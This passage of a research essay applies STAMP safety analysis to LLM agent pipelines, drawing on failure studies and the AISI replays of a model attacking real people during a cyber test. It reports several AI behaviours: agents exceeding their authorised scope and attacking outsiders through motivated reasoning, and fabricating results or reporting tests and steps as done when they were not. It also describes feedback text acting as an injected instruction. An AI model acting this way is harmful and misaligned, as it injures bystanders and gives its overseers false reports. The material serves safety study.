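A practical worry, separate from the objection that STAMP is true by definition, is that an analyst who looks for missing controls will find them everywhere. The refund pipeline's payment tool had no check on policy dates before January either, and it paid correctly. An STPA team would have been right to report the missing check then. But the check was missing from every successful run, so its absence alone cannot explain why the pipeline failed in May. The January policy change is also part of the explanation.

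Researchers could measure how serious this problem is by giving analysts a mix of unlabeled failed and successful runs and counting the missing controls they reported in each. No such test of CAST appears to have been published. Until then, analysts' best protection is to discard weak findings. Carlucci and colleagues dropped two candidate patterns from their FRAM analysis, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

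### Expert time

Leveson reports that comparisons in other industries found STPA cheaper than standard techniques, especially once people had training and experience. However, she gives no figures and says that cost comparisons with HAZOP are still needed. The fertilizer study's results on time are encouraging, but they come from one team at one plant.

The Uber exercise gives a rough minimum for the time a CAST analysis takes. Participants had an hour for each analysis, with the facts and the control structure already prepared. That is about twice as long as Zhang and colleagues' experts took to label a failure. A real CAST investigation would also require collecting records and interviewing people, which could easily take days. A company whose pipeline fails hundreds of times a month could not do that for every failure.

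### Can language models draft the analysis?

Much of STPA consists of asking the same questions about each control action in a long list, which looks like suitable work for a language model. Carlucci and colleagues used one model to draft loss scenarios and another to group them. They warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two early studies with poor results, in which fewer than half and about half of the model's outputs were correct. In their own software, people still define the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. The model then suggests unsafe control actions and scenarios, and an engineer rejects the wrong ones.

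*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical errors. A model may cite a safety standard that does not exist or does not apply, or write a constraint too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". It may also give a confident verdict with no second opinion. If the software around it keeps poor records, nobody can later tell which model and prompt produced a finding.

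Their tool uses ordinary code to deal with some of these errors. The model proposes the controllers and their control actions, and the software then creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe control action. The model has to fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. Other checks look for vague wording, doubtful standards and missing statements of confidence. The tool will not produce a PDF for distribution until the errors are fixed or an engineer has given a written reason for overriding them. These checks do not catch a controller that the model left out at the start.

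Tetteh and colleagues also gave the model 21 rules, such as that every safety constraint must name a responsible controller and include a testable condition. On 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, the average score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2 with the rules, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. But they wrote both the rules and the scoring guide, so the improvement may partly reflect how well the model followed their idea of a good analysis.

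The results depended heavily on the choice of model. Tetteh and colleagues used five models to analyse an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and an automatic landing system for drones. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. The longer list may contain more real hazards or more padding, and they cannot say which, because no safety engineers independently scored the results. Both models are now old. When the tool analysed its own design, a stronger pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8 covered all eight safety principles the researchers were looking for, while a weaker pair covered three.

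Repeated runs can also give different answers. An early experiment suggested that more elaborate instructions led the tool to cover more of those eight principles. When the researchers repeated it with fixed settings, the version with no instructions covered six and the version with the full set covered three. Further repeats suggested that much of this difference was random. Comparing two models was also difficult because the tool at first reported complete disagreement when they had only given the same controllers different names.

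Drafting is cheap, since all of these experiments together cost only tens of dollars in model use, but an engineer still has to check the draft. At five minutes for each of 183 unsafe control actions, the review would take more than 15 hours. Skimming the list would save time, but the engineer might miss both the model's mistakes and the few entries that mattered.

A model would help less with CAST, where much of the work is finding out what happened and why. Given a diagram of the refund pipeline, it could quickly flag that the orchestrator might pay a refund based on an expired policy. But the diagram would not show that the refund manager expected the software to prefer the newest document. Somebody would have to ask the manager and write down the answer before the model could use it.

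## Do recorded failures show bad steps or missing controls?

The refund run is a constructed example, so it cannot show how often real pipelines fail because an agent took a bad step and how often they fail because nothing caught the mistake. Two studies of recorded failures give some evidence. Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures in more than 1,600 traces by what went wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) followed 95 failures from the first mistake to the final answer.

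### Fourteen kinds of failure

Cemri and colleagues drew their categories from traces without starting from a theory of why pipelines fail. Six experts read 150 traces of programming and mathematics tasks from five multi-agent systems. They described each problem they saw and grouped similar ones until they found no new kinds in further traces. This took each expert more than 20 hours. Three experts then independently labeled the same traces, five at a time, and revised the definitions after discussing their disagreements. The result was MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), a list of 14 failure modes in three categories.

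| Category | Failure modes | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Ignoring the task's requirements; ignoring the assigned role; repeating steps; losing earlier conversation; not recognising when to stop | 44% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent; acting against one's own reasoning | 32% |
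| Verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking wrongly | 24% |

In the final rounds, the experts' agreement was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues point out that this figure is based on only 15 traces. The experts had also spent about ten hours resolving their disagreements, so people who had only the written definitions would probably agree less. OpenAI's o1 language model labeled all 1,642 traces, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

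MAST's category names already favour one explanation. MAST lists an agent's failure to follow its instructions under system design because Cemri and colleagues think unclear roles or a poor workflow often lie behind it. Most people would call it a bad step. Counting labels cannot test which explanation is right. When the team ran the same pipeline, MetaGPT, on two models, GPT-4o produced 39% fewer "system design" failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the model must have mattered too.

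### What redesigning the pipelines gained

Cemri and colleagues also changed two pipelines while keeping the underlying model the same. One of them, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents that play executives, programmers, reviewers and testers. In some runs, the product officer had ended discussions before the chief executive agreed. The new instructions let only the senior agent end a discussion and told the reviewers to look for unusual cases. A second change, to the pipeline's structure, sent the program back for more work until the technology officer confirmed that it satisfied every review.

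The other pipeline, built with the AG2 framework, solved mathematics problems with two agents. Its new instructions added a section on verifying the answer. The new structure used a solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the run.

| Pipeline and test | Original | New instructions | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval coding problems | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
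| AG2 with GPT-4, mathematics | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, mathematics | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

These are largely changes to controls in Leveson's sense, because they determine who may end the work and what must be true before it ends. They helped only a little. The largest gain, on the small programs, was five more successes out of 32, and ChatDev still failed on 19. With GPT-4, better instructions made a statistically significant difference, but the separate verifier did not. The experiments show that redesign can prevent failures without a better model. Whether it works better than finding and fixing the step at fault is unknown, because nobody tried that on the same pipelines.

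The same study's failure rates of 41% to 86.7% are for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and there does not seem to be a newer count for the same systems. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) later worked with researchers at IBM to apply MAST to agents that diagnose faults in IT systems. Runs averaged 2.6 failure modes each on Gemini-3-Flash and 5.3 on the weaker GPT-OSS-120B. Faulty verification was still very common. They advise letting an agent close a ticket only when a tool confirms the repair, for example by showing that the alert has cleared, and letting ordinary code decide when the run is over.

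### Following a fault through a run

A label such as "checking wrongly" describes a symptom, and a step label identifies one moment. To find out what happened in between, Wang and colleagues completed an episode record for each run. The record states where the fault entered, how it spread, whether anything contradicted it, who noticed it, what they did about it, and which controls could have caught it.

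One example comes from HyperAgent, a coding system in which a planner directs a navigator, an editor and an executor. The task was to fix a bug in a plotting library where a slider stopped other controls from responding. The executor wrote a test that opened a window somebody had to operate by hand, so it tested nothing. The executor still reported that the problem was solved, then added that the output was "just an example". The planner accepted the results, declared the solution tested and ended the run.

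The MAST labels for this run are for ignoring the assigned role and withholding information. Someone looking for one bad step could blame either the executor's report or the planner's acceptance of it. The episode record shows that the executor's caveat was lost between the two. This suggests a control that has the pipeline treat a repair as tested only if there is a record of the completed test.

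Wang and colleagues used a separate instance of Claude, a language model, for each trace. It read the trace from beginning to end and filled in a record of 38 fields according to written rules. Of the 95 failures, 88 came from the Who&When benchmark (29 from Magentic-One and 59 from CaptainAgent systems) and seven from the traces that people had labeled for MAST. Claude did not use the experts' Who&When labels, so the researchers could later compare its records with them.

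### Where the faults entered

| How the fault began | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An agent decided wrongly despite adequate information | 40 | 42% |
| An agent made up a fact, a result or an input | 25 | 26% |
| An agent misread or dropped something it had observed | 10 | 11% |
| Agents handed over work badly | 8 | 8% |
| A tool or interface was at fault | 7 | 7% |
| The task description was defective | 4 | 4% |
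| An outside system was at fault | 1 | 1% |

The made-up inputs include placeholders. One agent gave a tool the words "your Google Maps API key" instead of a real key, and the tool reported success. Most of the bad handovers happened in CaptainAgent systems, where the manager gave its team a garbled or different task, so the agents never saw the real question.

In the Who&When runs, the fault entered a median of 18% of the way through, and the median delay before the failure became visible was about two-thirds of the run. Wang and colleagues placed the origin at the same step as the human experts in 40 of the 88 runs, earlier in 37 and later in 11. When they placed it earlier, the plan or the list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the experts had chosen a step that acted on it. In most of the 11 later cases, the experts had chosen an error that the agents later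 repaired. Correcting a repaired error would probably not have saved the run, so some of the experts' labels in these cases may not meet the formal definition of a decisive error.

The two sets of answers were within one step of each other in 59% of runs. Many of the logs are short, which makes close answers more likely by chance. In a ten-step log, a random guess would be within one step of the label 28% of the time. On the longer Magentic-One logs, agreement within one step was 45%.

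The refund run would probably belong in the last row of the table, since the outdated policy was in the index before any agent acted. Only one of the 95 runs is in that row, and none began with a mistake by a person or an organisation. Wang and colleagues note that the collections they used contain no people. The runs therefore could not include a mistake like a refund manager forgetting to withdraw a policy.

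### Evidence that nobody used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 60 (88% of the 68), an agent had the evidence in its input and did not act on it. In 41 of these, no agent mentioned the evidence, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

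Noticing a problem did not help much either. An agent or a tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs, and in 14 others an agent expressed a doubt that was never followed up. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. For example, the orchestrator in Magentic-One often detected that the team was stuck in a loop. It then changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in a different form.

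These figures are weaker evidence for missing or weak controls than they look, because Wang and colleagues studied only runs that failed. Suppose agents notice and correct 90 of every 100 errors. Only the other ten can cause a failure, so a study of failed runs would find uncorrected errors even though the checks usually worked. Claude also had the information that every run had failed, so hindsight bias may have made the contradicting evidence look more obvious.

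Comparing failed runs with successful ones would help answer this question. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* and *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) both include this comparison for the failure mode "checking wrongly". The table shows the share of runs with this failure mode.

| System or model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
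| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |
| ChatDev | 25% | 20% |
| MetaGPT | 28% | 17% |

The first three rows, from *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, show large gaps, though some of the difference may come from how an incorrect check is defined. A check that approves a wrong answer is clearly incorrect, but an equally careless check looks fine if the answer happens to be right. The gaps are much smaller in the last two rows, from Cemri and colleagues, where the model that assigned the labels had no information about which runs had succeeded. These rows are also weak evidence, because their percentages are consistent with only about 30 runs per system. Together, the figures suggest that bad checks make failure more likely, but by an uncertain amount.

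Newer models still rarely check one another's claims. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs on models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. They found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. In one run, an agent said that an expert's report was "not provided". Another agent had the report, but nobody had asked for it.

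The agents in these runs worked for different people or organisations and could not open one another's files, so some claims would have been hard to check directly. Agents in an ordinary pipeline often have more access. No agent in any run, successful or failed, went back to a source, so the lack of checking cannot by itself explain why some runs failed. It does make a pipeline depend on each agent being right.

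### Which controls could have reached the faults

For each run, the annotator listed the controls that could have both observed the fault and affected it, then chose the most direct one.

| Control | Runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents did not use | 70 | 11 |
| Requirements and permissions fixed at the start of the task | 64 | 17 |
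| Checking assumptions against the real files, pages or databases | 41 | 17 |
| A rule for stopping a run that makes no progress | 38 | 14 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Tests | 20 | 8 |

Recording sources was most often the direct control because it would address made-up facts. If the software had stored only claims with a source, most made-up facts would never have reached another agent. A developer could implement that rule in ordinary code, at least to check whether a source is present.

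The independent judge's high score is less informative because an annotator who has found unused evidence will naturally conclude that a judge who read it would have seen the problem. An agent usually had the same evidence and ignored it, and a second language model might do so too. Wang and colleagues did not rerun the systems with any of these controls, so the table shows where controls might work but not how many failures they would prevent.

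The records are more informative about restoring a saved state, a control that would often fail. Many developers save a pipeline's state so they can return to an earlier point after a problem. Restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agent would have followed the same bad instructions again.

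The analysis also shows why the recommendation to "add verification" is too vague. Of the 95 runs, 44 included a check that approved something wrong. The original fault was a bad decision in 16 of these, a made-up fact in another 16, and a bad handover in six. A verifier would have to question the reasoning to catch a bad decision, look for a source to catch a made-up fact, and compare the task with the user's original request to catch a bad handover.

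### Answers that no agent wrote

Wang and colleagues repeatedly found Magentic-One runs that ended the same way. The orchestrator sent the language model a request to assess the team's progress, and the provider's content filter, which blocks material it classifies as unacceptable, rejected the request. The orchestrator stopped, and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

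A text search of all 184 Who&When logs found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) and in none of the CaptainAgent runs. In 25 of the 26, the harness supplied the final answer. This result is more certain than the others because it does not depend on Claude's judgment.

The experts who labeled Who&When had to name an agent for every failure. They named the orchestrator in four of the 25 runs and another agent, usually the web-browsing agent, in the other 21. None of these agents had written the answer that the benchmark marked wrong.

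The labels could still be right under the definition of a decisive error. If the browsing agent had found the information sooner, the team might have finished before the filter blocked anything. But the orchestrator might also have recovered from the browsing agent's mistake if the crash had not ended the run, and the logs cannot show which. Improving only the browsing agent would not fix the harness, which submits an answer even when no agent has one. The equivalent in the refund pipeline would be a harness that issued a refund after the orchestrator had crashed.

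STAMP handles this failure well because the harness is part of the control structure, and an analyst would ask what allows the harness to submit an answer. The episode record is less reliable here because Wang and colleagues treat the earliest fault as the main one. As a result, none of the 95 main faults is a crash of this kind, even though 16 of their 29 Magentic-One runs ended with an answer from the harness.

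They do allow for a second fault. They report 34 runs with a second fault in one passage and 26 in another, apparently because the 34 include eight runs in which the second fault was in the harness. In any of the 34, correcting only the first fault might not have prevented the failure.

### The case for blaming the step

In 75 of the 95 runs (79%), the failure began when an agent chose wrongly, invented something or misread what it saw. In the largest group, the agent had enough information to choose correctly. It had not been misled and no tool had broken, so the natural fix is to give that agent a better model or better instructions.

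Better models do seem to make fewer such mistakes, since there were fewer failure modes with Gemini-3-Flash. Developers who can remove most errors at the source may not need a separate check for each one. They would still need to know which steps go wrong, and step labels are a direct way to find out.

The unused evidence can also support this view. An agent makes another mistake when it ignores an input document that contradicts its answer, so one could fairly describe many of these runs as several bad steps in a row.

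### The case for missing controls

A language model will sometimes make mistakes, so a pipeline needs a way to stop a mistake from determining the outcome. In these runs, wrong information usually persisted for most of the run, passed between agents and reached the final answer. Even when the orchestrator detected a loop, it did not revise the assumption behind the loop. In Leveson's control-loop terms, the controller received feedback but did not correct its process model.

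Like the limit in the refund pipeline's payment tool, a rule that rejects facts without sources would work no matter which agent made the mistake.

The episode records also contain many specific findings that a developer can check and act on, such as "the harness printed an answer after the orchestrator had crashed" and "the planner accepted a test report with no record of a completed test." These findings support STAMP better than the overall percentage of unused evidence does.

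### Why these records cannot settle the question

The same failed run can count toward both the 79% that began with an agent's mistake and the 72% that contained contradicting evidence, because most failures need both an error and the lack of an effective correction. The two percentages are therefore not competing shares of the blame.

A comparison by Cemri and colleagues shows why we cannot simply divide failures between the model and the design. They ran two pipelines on two older models, testing each combination 100 times. The table shows in how many runs the agents failed to recognise when to stop.

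| Model | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | 94 | 3 |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion parameters | 97 | 76 |

In this case a developer needed both a suitable design and a capable model. The problem almost disappeared when MetaGPT used Qwen, but not when ChatDev used Qwen or when MetaGPT used CodeLlama. Someone who saw only the Qwen results would therefore blame ChatDev's design, while someone who saw only the MetaGPT results would blame CodeLlama.

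The choice of records also affects the answer. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) compares 397 failures described in research papers with 1,196 that developers reported on GitHub. Planning failures made up 8.1% of the failures in papers and 0.7% of those on GitHub. Failures of external tools and services made up 2.8% in papers and 26.3% on GitHub. The paper attributes 51.7% of the GitHub failures mainly to the agent and 47.5% mainly to something outside it.

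In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) studied 385 faults from 40 software projects and also found many causes outside the model. The two most common were data in a form another component did not expect (28.0%) and changes in software the project depended on (21.9%).

By contrast, only eight of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues studied began in a tool, an interface or an outside system. Neither benchmarks nor GitHub reports show the true mix of causes. Benchmarks usually supply a fixed question and working tools, so agents fail mainly through their own mistakes. Developers are more likely to report a problem on GitHub if a change to the code can fix it, so a model's bad judgment may go unreported.

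The episode records have further limits. Wang and colleagues have no figures for agreement between human annotators, and they expect a human check to change some of the categories in the table of origins. They selected the runs in batches rather than at random, although the Who&When runs were typical in length. The agents ran on models that are now old, and they worked in test environments. No run changed an outside system, so the records cannot show which controls would stop an irreversible action such as a payment.

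Even with a perfect trace, readers could disagree about what caused a failure. If the lookup agent's search results in the refund run had also included the current policy, one reader would call the agent's choice of the outdated policy a bad step, and another would blame its instructions for lacking a rule about dates.

Researchers could at least test which repair works better. They could make two copies of each failed pipeline, fix the blamed agent in one and add a control to the other, then run both on new tasks with the same budget.

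## What changes when the controller is an LLM agent?

Leveson developed STAMP for controllers that are people, organisations or ordinary programs. The CAST analysis of the refund run also treated four LLM agents as controllers and gave each one a process model in the same form as the refund manager's. This was enough to find useful repairs, but an agent differs from an ordinary program in every part of the control loop. The table compares the orchestrator with the payment tool.

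| Part of the loop | Payment tool (ordinary code) | Orchestrator (LLM agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Control algorithm | Code that an engineer can read | A trained model plus a prompt; the same input can lead to different actions |
| Process model | Variables, such as the price of the order | Whatever the model takes from its input and its training |
| Commands | An order number and an amount | Sentences that it has to interpret |
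| Feedback | The bank's confirmation | Text from agents and tools, which may contain instructions |
| Place in the hierarchy | Controls the account | Controls the payment tool and the other agents, while the engineers control it |

### The control algorithm

An engineer can predict what a thermostat will do by reading its rule. An agent's behavior is much harder to predict from its prompt, because it also depends on how the trained model applies the prompt. People are unpredictable too, so STAMP has always had to allow for controllers without a fixed rule. But developers often replace a program with an agent when the surrounding software still relies on a program's regularity.

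In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) concludes from a failure in a personal-assistant system that "instruction-following is a distribution, not a contract". A program read a model's output by position, so it always took a certain line as the title. When the model occasionally left out a line, every later field shifted, and users received messages with a separator string in place of the title.

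A CAST analyst therefore needs to report how often an unsafe control action occurs, and one successful test after a repair is very weak evidence that the repair worked.

Engineers of conventional control systems also rely on small changes in input causing small changes in output. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models don't guarantee this, since a slight rewording can change the response completely. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, rates the guarantees as weakest where the model issues actions directly. The best compromise it identifies is to keep a certified controller and let the model adjust only the controller's settings, within explicit limits. The refund company could similarly let the agents read the customer's request and fill in a form, while ordinary code decides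 whether the rules allow a payment.

The control algorithm can also change without anyone editing the pipeline's code. Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to their own analysis tool and identified hazards including unlogged model calls, results from different model versions, and governing instructions that changed between runs. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, treat a model upgrade as a control action by the data scientists. The upgrade is unsafe if they trust the new version's improvements without checking how it works with the rest of the software.

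### The process model

An engineer can print the payment tool's variables, but an agent's beliefs about a refund are spread across its context (all the text in its current input) and its weights (the numbers set by training). *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI controller's process model as an understanding based on training. This definition leaves out the context, which is where the mistake in the refund run came from.

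The two sources can conflict. Bellay and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a basketball player's former team even though it has access to more recent information. Similarly, a refund agent might have learned the company's 30-day limit from old web pages and keep applying it after the search has returned the 14-day policy. An agent can therefore receive correct feedback and still have an incorrect process model.

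An investigator can ask the agent what it believes, but the answer may depend on the question. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied this after a model attacked real people during one of the institute's security tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compared what several models did in a simulated replay with what they said when questioned. Asked whether an attack would harm a real person, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5.1 consistently said yes, yet they often continued the attack. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was slight at most. The process model an analyst recorded would therefore have depended on which question they asked.

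When the context fills up during a long task, the harness usually has the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary. The summary can record a guess as fact, and the evidence that might have corrected it may no longer be in the input. In the AISI incident, the summary described real people as if they were simulated characters.

### Commands in ordinary language

The payment tool accepts an order number and an amount, whereas the agents receive the refund manager's policy as a sentence, such as "Customers may return goods within 14 days." They have to decide whether to count from purchase or delivery, and what to do about a customer who was in hospital. This flexibility is a good reason to use an agent, but it also means a command can arrive intact and still have an effect nobody intended.

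Managers have the same problem with staff, and STAMP covers it. But an LLM agent may read much more into a command than a human colleague would. In a wider set of simulated tests, Järviniemi and colleagues found that some models, in their reasoning, treated a routine message to continue the task as permission to attack outsiders.

Bellay and colleagues suggest restricting the messages agents can send each other so that ordinary software can check them. In the refund pipeline, the reviewer could return separate fields for "arithmetic correct" and "policy in force", with "not checked" as a possible value. The orchestrator could then no longer mistake a check of the arithmetic for permission to pay.

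### Feedback that acts as an instruction

An LLM agent receives feedback and commands as text in the same input, so it can confuse them. If last year's refund policy included a note telling shop staff to "approve anything under 500 euros without further checks," the reviewer might follow it. By contrast, a faulty thermometer can give a thermostat the wrong temperature but cannot change its target temperature.

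Attackers exploit this confusion, as the EchoLeak flaw showed, but it also happens by accident. In the system Wu studied, a monitoring program sent an alert, and the software stored it in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert and told the user to change the computer's security permissions.

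The repair labeled alerts and removed them before the software assembled the model's input. In STAMP terms, this separates a feedback channel from a command channel, a separation that a conventional control system would have had from the start.

### Errors that become plausible content

Wu's study covers a single system that had been running continuously since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs and models from eight providers. Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator looked normal. In the most striking one, corrupted feedback became a news story:

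1. A malformed character cut short a request to a language model, and the server returned an error.
2. A logging function wrote the error message to the channel that another program was reading as data.
3. That program saved the error messages as if they were findings from the user's notes.
4. A second model call, with instructions to look for themes across the notes, received the error messages and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
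5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". A broken sensor usually leaves a gap or an odd reading, which gives the person in charge a chance to notice. Here the model filled the gap with fluent text, so the user received feedback that looked normal. The most important fix was a single redirection in the code that kept error messages out of the data channel.

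Wu argues that the model did what it was trained to do, and that the fault lay in the system that gave it polluted input. That is a fair reading, but a more careful model might have reported that its input consisted of error messages. A step-level analyst could reasonably blame step 4, even though fixing step 2 would also protect every later model that reads the same data.

People caught about 70% of the silent failures by reading what the system sent them. The system's 4,286 automated tests caught almost none, partly because any failure they caught would never have become a silent incident. Wu and a Claude model that helped run the system classified the incidents without independent annotators. Wu counts four incidents as fabrication, although in one of them an ordinary script produced the misleading text after a model call failed.

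### Controller and controlled process at once

The engineers control the orchestrator, which controls the payment tool, just as a middle manager has both a boss and subordinates. An LLM agent is unusual in how much it also controls itself, because it writes plans, notes and summaries that later become its own input.

In another of Wu's incidents, an agent finished a task and wrote "task complete" in a file, choosing a filename that the system reserved for control messages. Because of the file's contents, the system instructed the model to answer with a fixed code whenever nothing needed attention, and the software deleted that code from outgoing messages. Users received no replies for 13 hours. Each part worked as designed, but the agent had issued itself a command without any sign that it was doing so. The system now blocks agents from writing to such files.

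In most of Barrett and colleagues' causal factors, a human is the controller and the AI is part of the controlled process. The table gives some of their scenarios, with invented equivalents for the refund pipeline.

| Part of the loop | Scenario | In the refund pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Human's control algorithm | People depend on the AI too much to switch it off | The company keeps the pipeline running because it no longer has staff to handle refunds |
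| Timing | The AI acts faster than people can respond | The pipeline pays hundreds of refunds before anyone reads the first complaint |
| Human's process model | Training rewarded something slightly different from what the designers wanted, and the tests could not tell the two apart | The engineers think the reviewer looks for errors, but its training rewarded quick approval |
| Feedback | The AI gives false information about its own work | The orchestrator reports a policy check that never took place |
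| Controlled process | The AI disobeys because obeying would break a safety constraint | The manager orders all pending refunds paid by Friday, and the orchestrator holds back those the policy forbids |

In the last row, the agent prevents a loss by refusing a command, so an analyst who counted every disobeyed command as a failure would misclassify this case.

Barrett and colleagues exclude automated AI controllers, people who use AI to help them control something, and interactions among several agents. They also leave out management and regulators, except as a source of safety constraints. Their list therefore helps with the engineers' control of the refund pipeline, but not much with the orchestrator's control of the payment tool. Hong and colleagues also treat the model as an unreliable component that other controllers must keep within limits. An analyst of the refund pipeline has to draw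 each agent as both a controller and a controlled component.

### How far is this like human error?

Safety engineers have long experience with unreliable human controllers, and Bellay and colleagues ask how much of it applies to AI agents. They look for equivalents of twelve common causes of human error, known as the "dirty dozen". For example, lack of knowledge corresponds to an agent without the right reference material, which is close to what happened to the calculation agent. Fatigue corresponds to a task that needs more context than the agent can process. Pressure corresponds to an agent that puts speed before accuracy, or that completes two steps of a five-step task and reports all five as done.

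The comparison is useful as a checklist, but remedies for human operators don't always carry over to agents. An overloaded agent, for example, needs a shorter input or help from another agent rather than the rest a tired operator would need.

Bellay and colleagues also see weaknesses with no close human counterpart. Agents are sensitive to small changes in wording, and they repeatedly read their own output. An agent may correctly reject a forbidden action, describe nearly the same action in other words, and eventually accept it. People rationalise too, but an agent can do this many times in a few minutes.

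Safety researchers distinguish a person approach to error, which blames and retrains the individual, from a system approach, which changes the conditions around them. Bellay and colleagues recommend the system approach for agents but don't rule out better training. The person approach probably works better for agents than for people, since a company can retrain a model once and update every copy. Bellay and colleagues' article is a short proposal with no experiments, so it doesn't show which approach prevents more failures.

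### Why did the action make sense to the agent?

A CAST investigator can ask an operator why they acted as they did. The operator may forget or lie, but they were present for the events. An agent can also answer questions about a past run, but it writes the answer afterwards and may give a plausible explanation that had no effect on what it did.

The reasoning text that a model writes before acting is better evidence, though it is often incomplete. In the AISI replays, models explicitly considered whether they might do harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they continued an attack, depending on the model. A run without such reasoning doesn't show what the model would have done if it had considered the harm.

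Investigators have a large advantage with agents because they can return one to an earlier point in an incident, give it new information, and watch what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues did this with the AISI incident. Investigators at Moerdijk couldn't put the operators back at 21:28 and tell them that the catalyst could react.

#### The AISI replays

In the July 2026 test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. In its reasoning, the model described the people involved as simulated.

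An analyst who read that trace would probably write "believed the target was simulated" under "process model" and recommend telling the model the truth. Järviniemi and colleagues tested almost exactly this repair. They stopped the run just before a key action and edited the model's summary of its work. First they removed the wording that described real people as simulated. Then they added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They simulated the rest of the run without internet access.

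The clarifications did not lower the attack rate, and Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs with all 16 in place. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing, so the rate does not measure completed attacks. When they asked the model directly instead of letting it continue, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more than half the time, that an attack would harm real people and was out of scope.

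This is strong evidence that a simple mistaken belief does not explain the attacks. If the model had attacked only because it had not been told that the maintainer was real, telling it should have reduced the attacks.

A direct order had far more effect. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. One of the 16 clarifications had already excluded these people from the authorised targets, so the model seems to have responded much more to the prohibition than to the information behind it.

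#### A belief that follows the action

The model may still have held a false belief while it was working, even if it gave the right answer when questioned at the start. Järviniemi and colleagues questioned it again after each turn of the attack. The longer the attack went on, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence does not seem to explain the change. A second model reviewed the tool results in the 25 runs and judged that in 18 of them the results counted against any link between the maintainer and the test.

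Many of Mythos 5's reasons were also poor. It treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such tools. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to complete the task.

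In Leveson's control loop, the process model guides the action. Here the chosen action seems to have partly shaped the belief. People do this too, but if the action produces a false belief, correcting that belief will not reliably prevent the action.

In four earlier incidents, by contrast, the controllers were misinformed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers these incidents, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. According to the test instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Correcting the instructions or the connection would be an obvious repair. Even so, Anthropic found biased reasoning by Mythos 5 in one of the incidents, so a controller can be misinformed and also misuse the information it has.

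#### When a replay stops being a fair test

A replay is informative only if the agent behaves as it would have in the original run. In 9% of the replays, Mythos 5 considered whether its tool results were simulated, which is too few replays to explain its behaviour. GPT-6 Astra suspected a simulation so often that the researchers left the model out of their main replay results. In 89% of runs in their wider set of tests, it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

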